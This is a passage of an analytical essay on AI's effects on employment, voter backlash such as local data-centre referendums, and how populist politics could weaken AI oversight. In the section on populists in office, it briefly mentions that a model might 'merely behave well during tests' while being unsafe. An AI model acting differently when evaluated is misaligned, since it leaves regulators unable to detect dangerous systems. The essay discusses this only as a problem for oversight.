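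There is weak evidence that AI is reducing entry-level work. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed across the whole economy. If the average had been 20%, the share would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%. But graduates' unemployment rate had already overtaken that of all workers in late 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT. In BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, Levanon blames both AI and a long-standing oversupply of graduates.

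Layoffs are easier to count, but it is harder to tell whether AI caused them. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in an economy where employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone. The count leaves out vacancies that companies decided not to fill. It may also include cuts that companies wanted to make anyway, since AI can be a convenient excuse, as a labour researcher suggests in Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. Companies cited AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, and the technology's real effect is unlikely to have fallen by 97% in five months.

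AI has also created jobs. Goldman estimates that construction linked to data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, employs 319,000 more people than it would on its normal trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few suit a laid-off customer-service agent.

Goldman acknowledges in its 2027 outlook that the feared wave of AI layoffs did not arrive in 2026. The bank expects employers to keep hiring and firing at low rates for another year before AI displaces more people (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). In November, the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was the lowest on record.

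The unemployment rate can miss this kind of loss because it counts only people who are looking for work. In November 2026, employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0% because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). A graduate who gives up on finding a first job and returns to university does not count as unemployed. But people also leave the workforce when they retire, so the decline in the workforce does not measure how many people AI has discouraged from looking for work.

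### Exposure and forecasts

*Exposure* measures how much of the work in a job or region AI could affect, not how many jobs are lost. The International Monetary Fund's widely repeated figure of 60% of jobs in rich countries measures exposure, and the Stimson Center's *AI and Jobs* (2025) explains that about half of those jobs may benefit from AI. In the late 2010s, radiologists seemed so exposed that people discussed whether to stop training them, but radiologists are as busy as ever, partly because scans have become cheaper.

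Forecasts vary widely and need further assumptions about what employers will do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Nothing like that had happened eighteen months later, although the period he named runs until 2030.

Economists expect much less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public on how AI would affect the American economy. About 560 people took part between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Morningstar. The economists thought moderate or rapid AI progress was more likely than not, but predicted that growth and employment would stay close to existing trends.

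The survey also asked them to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then they forecast unemployment of only 6%. They expected a larger fall in *labour force participation*, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, from 62.6% in 2025 to 59% in 2030 and 55% in 2050 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

Combining the two rates gives the share of adults who have a job:

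share of adults in work = participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

The share of adults in work is about 60% in 2025 (62.6% × 0.96) and about 55.5% in the rapid scenario for 2030 (59% × 0.94). It falls by 4.6 percentage points, although unemployment rises by only 2. If everyone who had left the workforce were still looking for a job, unemployment would be about 11%, which is within Amodei's range. Some of those people would have retired anyway, and the economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance. Still, the two forecasts differ less about what very capable AI would do to employment than it appears from their unemployment figures.

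The economists also disagreed widely with each other. Their forecasts of labor force participation in 2050 under rapid AI progress mostly ranged from 45.5% to 61%, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. They disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how capable AI would become, so better predictions of AI's abilities would not settle their disagreement.

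Goldman forecasts that up to 9% of American workers, or about 15 million people, could lose their jobs to AI over a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The bank's August 2025 estimate was 6% to 7%. Both estimates assume that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%, so the change suggests how uncertain they are. Many of the 15 million would find other work. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 6 to 16 million Americans may have to change occupation over the next decade, even though the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces.

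### Why many jobs may survive

A job usually combines many tasks, and an employer can remove the worker only if machines can do all of them or if someone else takes on the rest. The economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla argue that complex jobs are therefore harder to automate fully. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of mastering each task, independently of the others. It then has a 59% chance of mastering every task in a five-task job, but only a 12% chance in a twenty-task job. A lawyer with many tasks exposed to AI could be safer than someone in a simpler job with less exposure.

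The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares work to a sandwich with shrinking meat and a growing bun, because people spend more time checking and supervising what AI produces. Managers may also keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output. The political writer Richard Hanania lists eight such reasons, including having people to boss around and someone to share the blame.

When work gets cheaper, demand for it can also grow. Amodei has since made this point, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job." This is possible, but each worker could then produce about ten times as much, so customers would have to buy about ten times as much to keep everyone employed. They might buy that much more software, but a company needs its payroll done only once a month.

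New kinds of work may also appear, as they did after earlier technologies. Ramírez and colleagues expect growth in healthcare, construction and management. But only about one in seven of the workers who must change occupation could do so with little or no retraining, and about 85% of the growing jobs require a licence, certificate or other credential. Most of the new jobs may go to people other than the displaced workers, as happened in the American towns that lost factories to Chinese competition. Unlike looms and robots, AI might also learn to do the new work.

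### AI and the China shock

| | China shock | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1.5 to 2 million US factory jobs | 1.5 million white-collar jobs missing for all reasons, and forecasts of up to 15 million workers displaced |
| Speed | Seven years for most of the loss | Slow so far, with most of the forecast losses spread over about a decade |
| Occupations | Factory workers | Programmers, customer-service agents and office staff |
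| Geography | Towns that depended on one or two industries | Big cities and other centres of office work |
| Visible culprit | China, and politicians who signed trade deals | AI companies, though the cause of any one lost job is often unclear |
| Was the economy growing? | Yes, for most of the period | Yes, so far, but the largest losses may wait for a recession |

The similar figures for scale are misleading because the estimate for the China shock is meant to exclude job losses with other causes, while the count of missing white-collar jobs includes losses from every cause. But if Goldman's forecast is right, AI will displace about 1.5 million workers a year, at least five times the yearly pace of the China shock.

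Reduced hiring is a smaller difference between AI job loss and the trade shock than it appears, because more than half of the long-run fall in factory employment after the China shock came from young people who never entered the industry. However, residents of a furniture town could see the closed factory, while a graduate whose application gets no reply may never learn whether AI was involved.

The geography of exposure has changed more. Earlier automation mainly threatened less-educated workers, and Brookings' *Automation perpetuates the red-blue divide* found that congressional districts that voted Republican in 2018 were more exposed to it. Generative AI mostly affects office work. Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure* ranked American counties by the share of workers whose tasks AI could handle. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, although Donald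 Trump won the great majority of all counties. They include Manhattan and Seattle's King County (Bove 2026, *AI anxiety is mostly a blue state problem*).

Big cities have many kinds of employer, so they may absorb job losses better than a town with one factory. But moving to another city does not help a translator if AI has reduced the demand for translators everywhere. The losses may also have little effect on national elections if they only change the size of Democratic majorities in safe places. Bove points out, however, that Arizona and Georgia, two closely fought states, are also highly exposed.

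This map shows where AI could affect work, but it doesn't show where people will lose jobs. Ramírez and colleagues expect the lowest-paid two fifths of jobs to account for more than 70% of the shrinking employment, mainly in office support, retail and transport. People do those jobs in every part of the country. If the forecast is right, the voters who lose work will be poorer and less concentrated in Democratic cities than the map suggests.

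Workers also have a clearer target for their anger than they had with robots. The heads of AI companies have repeatedly gone on television to predict mass unemployment, which no widely known robot-maker did. Employers reinforce the message when they blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. AI could therefore get the blame for more layoffs than it causes, while its effect on hiring goes mostly unnoticed.

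### Growth without jobs

The political scientist Andrew Hall argues in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) that AI could produce a kind of politics the United States has never seen on this scale. In an ordinary recession, output and employment fall together, and many rich people lose money too. Hall thinks losses among the rich helped make Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal reforms of the 1930s possible. If AI companies' predictions come true, output will grow quickly while jobs disappear and a small group becomes extremely rich. Voters would be angry about missing out on a boom.

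In May 2026 Hall saw anxiety about AI but no backlash. He predicts a backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people widely blame AI. He calls the two-point threshold arbitrary, but supports it with recent estimates suggesting that a one-point rise in unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. A two-point loss would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024.

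Goldman's research casts doubt on the idea that the jobs will vanish during a boom. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy was growing, but fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never recovered. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Companies seem to put off painful reorganisations until a downturn forces them to cut costs, when managers who like having staff under them are less able to keep them.

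If AI follows this pattern, the first large job losses will look like those of an ordinary recession, and voters may blame the president or the central bank. Hall's jobless prosperity could still come during the recovery, when output rises again and the routine jobs do not return, much as happened on a smaller scale after the technology bust of 2001. But by then the public may already have settled on another explanation for the job losses.

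The two-point threshold is the weakest part of the argument. Hall's rule is that each additional point of unemployment lowers the incumbent's vote share by one point, so two points is only the size of swing that would change the winner of a close election. As Hall acknowledges, the rule also comes from periods when growth and employment mostly moved together. If AI raises both growth and unemployment, the growth might soften the effect of unemployment on votes or make people angrier. An incumbent's defeat would be a backlash against AI only if voters or the winning party demanded action against it.

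The China shock changed who won seats in Congress, although it was too small to raise national unemployment by two points. Even 2 million lost jobs amounted to little more than 1% of the American workforce. The losses mattered politically because they fell heavily on particular places. AI could cause a backlash in the same way if it hit a few occupations or cities very hard.

The unemployment rate is also a poor measure of job loss that happens mainly because employers hire fewer people. In the economists' rapid-progress scenario, AI overtakes people at most kinds of work, yet unemployment rises only from 4% to 6%, just reaching Hall's threshold. Local voters were already rejecting data centres in November 2026, when unemployment was 4.0%. This doesn't fit Hall's prediction well, although much of the opposition was about electricity and water rather than jobs.

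### People who keep their jobs

Hall's rule about votes implies that most of the voters who turn against a government in hard times still have work. Suppose unemployment rises by two points and the president's party loses two points of the vote. Two per cent of the labour force is about 1.2% of adults, and perhaps half of them supported that party before. Even if they all deserted it, they would account for only 0.6 points of the loss. More people pass through unemployment during a year than the rate shows, but they would be unlikely to explain the whole swing. The economist George Stigler made the same observation in 1973.

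One explanation, from the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, is that people judge the national economy largely by what is happening to people like themselves. In one scenario from the job site Indeed, reported by HR Dive, AI replaces so many tasks that unemployment in the information sector reaches 21.2% by 2032. A programmer who kept their job would see about one in five colleagues out of work and might conclude that the whole economy was failing, whatever the national figures showed.

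AI job loss can also have political effects through families. A nurse or an electrician whose own job is safe may have a daughter living at home with a good degree and no job offers. If the daughter has stopped applying, the unemployment rate excludes her, but her situation may well affect how both her parents vote.

People who keep their jobs can also lose out directly. When few companies are hiring, an employee who asks for a raise cannot credibly threaten to leave. Hourly pay rose by 3% in the year to November 2026 while prices rose by about 3.7%, although nobody has shown that AI caused the gap. Accountants or insurance clerks could also turn towards right-wing populism while still employed if their occupations shrink, like the routine workers Kurer studied.

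The threat of losing their jobs to robots seems to have discouraged many workers from voting. AI may not have that effect, because the office workers most exposed to it are better educated than factory workers, and educated people vote more regularly.

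## How voters and governments have reacted to AI

By late 2026 many Americans expected AI to make jobs harder to find, but hardly any named it as the main reason for their vote. Yet in almost every place that put data centres on the ballot, the opponents of building them won. People can vote against a data centre for reasons that have little to do with AI.

### Job fears and voting priorities

Wilkins, in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis*, cites a survey in which seven in ten people in the United States thought AI would make it harder to find work. People can believe this and still feel safe in their own jobs, but Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, found that workers aged 41 or under saw a much higher risk of AI replacing them than older workers did. The survey covered 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely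 drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Michigan, heard similar fears from young union members there. Some worried that they would spend years training and go into debt, only for AI to eliminate the jobs they had trained for.

Technology executives helped create these fears and have lately tried to calm them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2023 that "jobs are definitely going away, full stop." According to Wilkins, Altman now thinks gloom about jobs is probably wrong in the long term.

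AI ranked near the bottom in polls asking voters what mattered most in the November 2026 US midterm elections. Hartig (2026) reports in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* that the economy came first among supporters of both parties. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes a survey in which about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. In an October NBC News poll, 3% put AI data centres first. In a post-election poll by the Republican polling firm Cygnal, 1% said AI had driven their vote, the lowest figure for any option listed.

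But in the exit polls, more than half of voters said data centres had been a major factor, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). These results can all be right. If 100 voters all care most about prices, and 55 of them also care a lot about data centres, a question about the single most important issue would put data centres at 0%, while a question about major factors would put them at 55%. Asking about data centres by name may also have prompted some people to call them important.

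Voters can give AI a low priority and still want it restricted. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A politician would probably please many voters by restricting AI companies, but may not lose many votes by leaving them alone.

### The votes against data centres

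Local voters had begun rejecting data centres months before the midterms. In April 2026 Port Washington, a small Wisconsin city with a data centre project that President Trump supported, voted by about two to one to restrict future projects. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, describes it as the country's first such vote. In June more than 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a permanent ban, according to Inside Towers' *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban*.

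On 3 November opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local contests, according to a count by the election website Ballotpedia, cited by Mills. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have allowed or helped them. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) uses a wider count, in which the restrictive side won 46 of 47 measures, with a median of about 77% of the vote. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters overturned the city council's decision to open some 546 acres to data centres, even though the developer's plans had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

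The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of the 430 voters rejected a proposal to require an outside review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could go ahead. The ballot text there didn't mention data centres, which may have made a difference. Lundry found that the restrictive side averaged 76% of the vote where the text mentioned them and 64% where it didn't.

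These places are not a random sample of the country, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where a project has already made people angry. The 47 contests also drew only about 260,000 votes, well under 1% of the national total. However, national polls also show opposition. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a survey in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community, and the exit polls showed that most Republicans did too.

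It is harder to tell whether data centres changed who won office. Democrats took control of Congress, while political groups funded by the AI industry struggled to turn their spending into victories (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on data centres (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). In CBS News exit polls (2026), Ohio voters who opposed a local data centre backed the Democrat Sherrod Brown for Senate.

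Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that voters hostile to data centres punished Trump, who was almost the only national politician to praise them. Lundry thinks that voters were really angry about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of the problem they could see. The two accounts overlap, since Reason agrees that people mainly fear higher electricity prices.

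Lundry's reading fits the candidates' results better. Republicans who opposed data centres still mostly voted Republican, and Democrats who mentioned data centres in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left little contrast between the parties. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, became more sceptical of them before the election but still lost. Alternatively, candidates in difficult races may have been more willing to campaign on the issue. Either way, the local ballots are good evidence that people oppose data centres, but only weak evidence that this opposition decided national races.

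### Were people voting about jobs?

Few of the reported objections to data centres concern AI taking people's jobs. In Monterey Park, residents complained about noise, air pollution and electricity rates, according to Governing. Elsewhere people worry about water. When people mention jobs, they mostly complain that data centres create so few. A developer might answer that complaint by paying more local tax to make up for the noise and power lines, but this would not help an accountant who expects AI to replace accountants.

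A local ban doesn't protect that accountant either, because the company can build its data centre in another county and sell the same AI service to the accountant's employer. If people had been voting to save their jobs, a local ban would have been a very ineffective way to do it.

Voters who object to AI may not have had a better target than data centres, because residents can vote on a rezoning but not on whether insurers should replace their clerks. Brent Buchanan, head of Cygnal, heard people in focus groups describe data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, considers the complaints about bills and water reasonable, but thinks wider worries about AI also affect how people see the buildings. Mamo found that voters were less angry about any particular use of AI than about a world that seemed to be moving beyond their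 control.

Vote totals can't separate these motives. A better test would compare towns with similar electricity prices and water supplies to see whether opposition was stronger where more people do work that AI can do. Until someone does this, it seems safest to treat job fears as a possible cause of the opposition, but not the main one.

The campaigns count as a backlash because organised groups set out to stop something and succeeded, but they targeted the buildings, not the use of AI at work.

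### Prices, offshoring and AI

The emphasis on bills fits an experiment by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*. They asked 6,000 people in the United States and Canada about scenarios in which generative AI or *offshoring* (moving work abroad) changed both employment and prices. They randomly varied several features of the scenarios to see how much each one affected people's answers, a method called a *conjoint experiment*. One person might consider AI that lowers prices but eliminates jobs, while another considers offshoring with the same effects.

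In every scenario in the experiment, people reacted at least as strongly to a change in prices as to a change in jobs. If this holds outside the experiment, AI might keep some public support while displacing workers, provided it makes goods and services noticeably cheaper. So far, though, many voters think AI is pushing up electricity prices.

People also preferred AI to offshoring, which agrees with Di Tella and Rodrik's finding that people demand more protection after a factory closure when the work goes abroad. The preference was strongest among Democrats. This is consistent with the midterms, in which most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, because someone can prefer AI to offshoring and still dislike a data centre next door. The scenarios were hypothetical, and people who have lost a job may care less about lower prices than they had imagined.

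### Do people who fear AI vote for populists?

Studies of robots found that people whose work was vulnerable were more likely to support the radical right. Jacobs looked for a similar pattern with AI by asking people how likely they thought AI was to replace their job within ten years, and whether they intended to vote for a right-wing or populist party. The analysis covers 5,295 people, divided into four groups by whether they valued their work mainly for its pay, purpose, company or status.

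Fear of replacement had no clear link with voting intention in any group. The largest estimate was for people who valued status, where each standard deviation of extra fear multiplied the odds of supporting such a party by about 1.11 (e^0.10). If 30% of a group supported these parties, that increase in fear would raise the share to about 32%. The margin of error runs from about 29% to 35%, so the survey can't rule out a moderate effect.

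The link may be weak partly because some workers who expect AI to replace their jobs don't expect to suffer. Among workers who thought AI would replace them, about half of those who valued purpose, company or status expected it to increase the work available in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for the pay. Polls that count everyone who expects to be replaced by AI will therefore overstate how many people are angry about it.

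People who expected AI to harm jobs throughout their industry were much more pessimistic about its effect on politics. In Britain, where Jacobs asked additional questions, they were also more likely to think that the political and economic system was "rigged". But pessimistic people may give negative answers to every question, and people who already distrust the system may expect the worst from AI. Jacobs stresses that the survey cannot show which attitude came first. Google DeepMind, the AI company where Jacobs works, supported the research.

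The four groups exclude adults without a job, so the results provide little evidence about people who have lost work. They do suggest that money alone may not make up for losing a job, since one in five workers said they would keep theirs even if they could leave it for a guaranteed income worth 120% of their salary.

### A hiring boom that helped Democrats

The best evidence on real votes concerns people whom AI helped. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,715 American counties between the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. It measured how much the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills grew in each occupation, and weighted that growth by each county's mix of occupations in about 2009. This is another version of the shift-share design used to study trade and robots.

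A county with one standard deviation more growth in AI hiring gave Democrats 3.4 percentage points more of the vote. The gain was about 5 points in strongly Republican counties and 2 points in strongly Democratic ones. Antoniades and colleagues suggest this happened because moderate voters rewarded President Biden's party for a good local job market, and because AI jobs attracted educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic.

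The size of the effect is hard to believe. One standard deviation was an increase in AI's share of vacancies of roughly one advertisement in a thousand, and it seems unlikely that so few jobs moved the vote more than three times as far as the China shock did. Growth in AI hiring may partly reflect that a county was prospering or changing in other ways. Antoniades and colleagues adjusted for many such differences, compared counties within the same congressional district, and found no similar pattern between 2016 and 2020, but these checks cannot rule out every other explanation.

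Even if the estimate is right, it shows little about displacement. A county where insurers have stopped hiring clerks because of AI doesn't stand out in this measure unless employers there are also advertising for AI skills. If voters were rewarding the president's party for a strong job market, they might punish whichever party holds the presidency when the job market is weak. Antoniades and colleagues say their results describe an early phase, before any large job losses.

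### What politicians offer

Politicians have so far offered very little to people who could lose out from AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examined 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 and found only 5,317 that dealt with AI and work. A language model sorted the solutions politicians proposed into four types, and the researchers checked its work against speeches that people had classified.

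| Response | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Helping firms adopt AI, infrastructure, national AI strategies | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Workers' say over AI, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Retraining, lessons in using AI | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income | 2.3% |

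Compensation came up about 125 times in more than three years. Even when politicians discussed regulation, it often had little to do with layoffs. The largest part concerned copyright and the protection of creative work and the media.

Chueri and Törnberg suggest that compensation is rare because AI has not yet produced a large, recognisable group of losers. This explanation makes sense, but workers who start bargaining after AI has replaced them will have less bargaining power than the dockworkers of 1960, who won their fund while employers still needed their agreement.

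Demands to restrict AI came mainly from the radical left, and about nine in ten of its speeches that took a clear view of AI described it as a threat to work. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally but leaned towards adoption. Like conservatives and liberals, the radical right presented AI mainly as an opportunity and a matter of national strength.

The radical right may still gain from AI job losses, since parties benefited from the use of robots while hardly mentioning them. These parties may also change their position quickly if layoffs become common. Parliamentary speeches are an imperfect guide to policy, because a government may pass laws that differ from what it said in debate.

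In the United States, the left has made the most direct case against AI on behalf of workers. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, far more than economists have forecast. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres.

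Critics on the right also distrust big technology companies but face more obstacles. In 2025, Leicht argued in *AI & Jobs* that Republicans would struggle to campaign against AI because they were in power as it expanded and depended on an alliance with technology investors. The office workers most exposed to AI also tend to live in Democratic cities, which gives Republican politicians less reason to worry about them. Leicht expected Republicans to talk about construction and factory jobs instead.

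The midterms only partly support this. Democrats ran against data centres, but some Republicans also became critical of them, and Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the local votes. Neither party said much about displaced workers. Mamo admitted that there was not yet a strong set of policies to offer them. He mentioned training and possible rules for AI layoffs, but said it would be difficult to tell which layoffs AI had caused. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had the same difficulty identifying layoffs caused by imports.

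### China's limits on visible displacement

China's leaders don't face competitive elections, but they fear protests, and local officials have already slowed some uses of AI that threatened jobs. *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) describes how taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned the city in 2024 to restrict driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu. The authorities then stopped approving new vehicles for several months. According to a single industry representative who spoke to Scanlon, Meituan, the country's largest food delivery company, had also limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect the company's millions of couriers.

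In 2025 a Chinese court ruled that a company could not dismiss a worker only because AI had taken over the job. The company first had to try to renegotiate the contract, retrain the worker or find them another post. Beijing's labour bureau published the decision as a model for similar disputes. The central government has called on officials to assess the employment risks of AI, and in January 2026 the labour ministry announced plans for a policy on AI and jobs.

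At the same time, the government wants AI adoption in key sectors to reach 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Scanlon concludes that the government's concern for stability may slow adoption more than people in Washington assume. The examples so far involve delays and conditions, and none shows the government giving up its targets.

These measures mainly protect people who already have jobs and whose protests would be easy to see. They do less for young people looking for work, whose unemployment rate was 16.9% in March 2026 for reasons that go well beyond AI. The court ruling might even hurt them, since a company that cannot easily replace its staff with AI has a reason not to hire.

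### Violence against people and sites linked to AI

A few people have turned to violence. On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Four days later a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Investigators say he had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Neither attack appears to have been about lost jobs.

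*Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026) argues that political violence becomes more likely when people suffer tangible harm and believe they have no legitimate way to put it right. AI may add to the danger because it is often unclear who made a harmful decision. Workers replaced by an automated system may not find anyone who chose to replace them, and may blame whoever is visible, such as an executive, a researcher or a local politician.

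Veilleux-Lepage offers this as a theory and does not claim to predict attacks. He also warns that many of the grievances he describes are legitimate, and that treating opposition to AI as a security threat would probably make violence more likely. If he is right, the local referendums may have made people safer. Voters in Wilmington who disliked what their council had done could overturn it by voting, but workers who lose a job to AI have no comparable way to challenge the decision.

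## How a backlash could weaken or strengthen AI oversight

The effect of a backlash on AI oversight depends on what politicians do once public anger has brought them to office. Residents can overturn a rezoning in a local ballot, but politicians decide whether government scientists test an AI model before its release.

No government has yet come to power because AI destroyed jobs, so nobody can directly study how such a backlash would affect AI oversight. The closest evidence is what populist governments have done to courts, civil servants and treaties. The rest is conjecture, though some of it is plausible.

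### Populists in office

In *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023) identified 51 populist presidents and prime ministers who governed between 1900 and 2020 in 60 large countries. They searched 770 books and articles to classify almost 1,500 leaders, and counted only clear cases. They estimated the populists' effects on their countries using the *synthetic control method*, which compares each country with a weighted average of other countries.

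Suppose that for the 15 years before a populist took office, a country's judicial independence score tracked a blend of 60% of country A's score and 40% of country B's. If A later scores 80 and B scores 70, the blend scores 76. If the country itself scores 66, the populist's estimated effect is a loss of 10 points.

Ten years after a populist took office, countries scored 5 to 15 points lower than their twins on indexes of independent courts, fair elections and free media. Funke and colleagues compare this drop to the difference between Norway and Colombia. The decline began soon after the populist took office and continued for more than a decade. Only 8 of the 51 leaders became fully authoritarian, and most of those are historical cases. But populists stayed in office for eight years on average, twice as long as other leaders, so officials who hope to outlast a hostile government may have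 to wait many years.

Populists often win after an economic crisis, which might have damaged institutions even without them. A twin that matched the country in calmer times may not capture this damage. The three indexes also don't cover independent agencies. Courts and newspapers matter for AI oversight because regulators need judges to enforce their decisions and whistleblowers need somebody to publish what they know. But a government could leave both alone and still ruin an AI regulator by driving out its experts.

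Italian towns provide better evidence about what happens to experts under populists. *A costly commitment* (Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni, 2024) uses data on more than 8,000 municipalities over more than 20 years to compare towns where a populist narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where one narrowly lost. These towns should be similar in other ways, since a few votes decided the result. Under populist mayors, more top officials left, mainly because the mayor forced them out, and the share of staff with a degree fell sharply. The towns also repaid less of their debt, and more of their contracts ran over budget.

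Bellodi and colleagues think populists promise voters specific actions whatever the consequences, then remove the experts who object that the promises are unworkable. An AI regulator would be vulnerable to this because few people can tell whether a model is safe or merely behaves well during tests, and most of them could earn more at an AI company. If the regulator lost these experts, it would keep its legal powers but might no longer notice a dangerous model.

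National civil servants can have more protection than officials in an Italian town. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) found that between 1997 and 2019 American political appointees turned over with each president but career civil servants did not. The data end before Donald Trump's second administration, which shed more than 200,000 federal workers in 2025.

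Yet Trump's record on AI suggests that populists do not always weaken oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that his administration in effect requires developers to get approval before they release their most advanced models. A White House body called the SI Force has given those developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This is much more oversight than the United States had at the start of the year, but it rests on administration policy, which a president can drop faster than Congress can repeal a law.

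### Leaving an international agreement

Populists also tend to loosen their countries' ties with others. Funke and colleagues found that trade and financial integration declined under populist leaders relative to the artificial twins. Leaving a treaty is a sharper break, and a politician can use job losses to justify it, as happened when the United States left the Paris climate agreement.

When Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, he cited an estimate that the agreement could eliminate 2.7 million American jobs by 2025. "I was elected to represent the citizens of Pittsburgh, not Paris," he said. Pittsburgh's mayor replied that the city would follow the agreement anyway.

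Countries could not give notice of leaving the Paris Agreement until three years after it took effect, and then had to wait another year to leave. The first US withdrawal therefore took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost, and the United States rejoined under Joe Biden in February 2021. Trump started a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took only a year because the three-year wait had already passed.

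It is hard to know how much of this to blame on populism. George W. Bush, a more conventional Republican, had already rejected the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, in 2001. *Hello, goodbye* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2019) examined about 200 withdrawals from international organisations since 1945 and found that countries left more often when their interests diverged from other members' or when a leading state had already left, and that nationalism was not the main driver.

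A country's exit would probably damage an AI treaty more than it damaged the Paris agreement. Under Paris, each country sets its own climate target, so the others could carry on without the United States. If a treaty limited how powerful trained AI systems could be, and either the United States or China left, the other would have a strong reason to leave too. A long notice period might help, as it did with Paris, but a government in a hurry could break the rules instead of waiting.

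### Rules that miss the danger

Voters may get tough laws on AI that do little about its most dangerous abilities. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives two examples of people protecting existing arrangements for their own sake: resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Such a ban may save some lawyers' jobs, but it would not stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

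Bans on new data centres have a similar problem, because existing ones would keep running models that have already been trained. A nationwide moratorium like the one that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed would probably slow the growth of computing power, which some people worried about AI would welcome. But it would apply equally to data centres that run payroll systems and those that train the most capable AI models.

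Passing a crude rule such as a moratorium could make better rules less likely, mainly because legislators have limited time and may think they have already dealt with AI. This is an untested guess about how legislators would behave, and crude rules don't necessarily prevent better ones.

### AI policy as a party badge

Oversight could also weaken if one party adopts it as a cause and the other opposes it in response. Job fears make this more likely, because the parties' voters do different kinds of work. Leicht expects people to judge even news about safety rules and new models by what it means for jobs. Republicans, who had allied themselves with technology companies, would then need to keep voters from concluding that AI job losses call for regulation. Leicht therefore thinks it would be a mistake to count on job losses to build support for strong AI rules.

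If that happened, each new government could undo the previous one's work. Companies might delay spending on compliance in the hope that the next government would abolish the rules, and skilled people would hesitate to join an agency that might not exist in four years.

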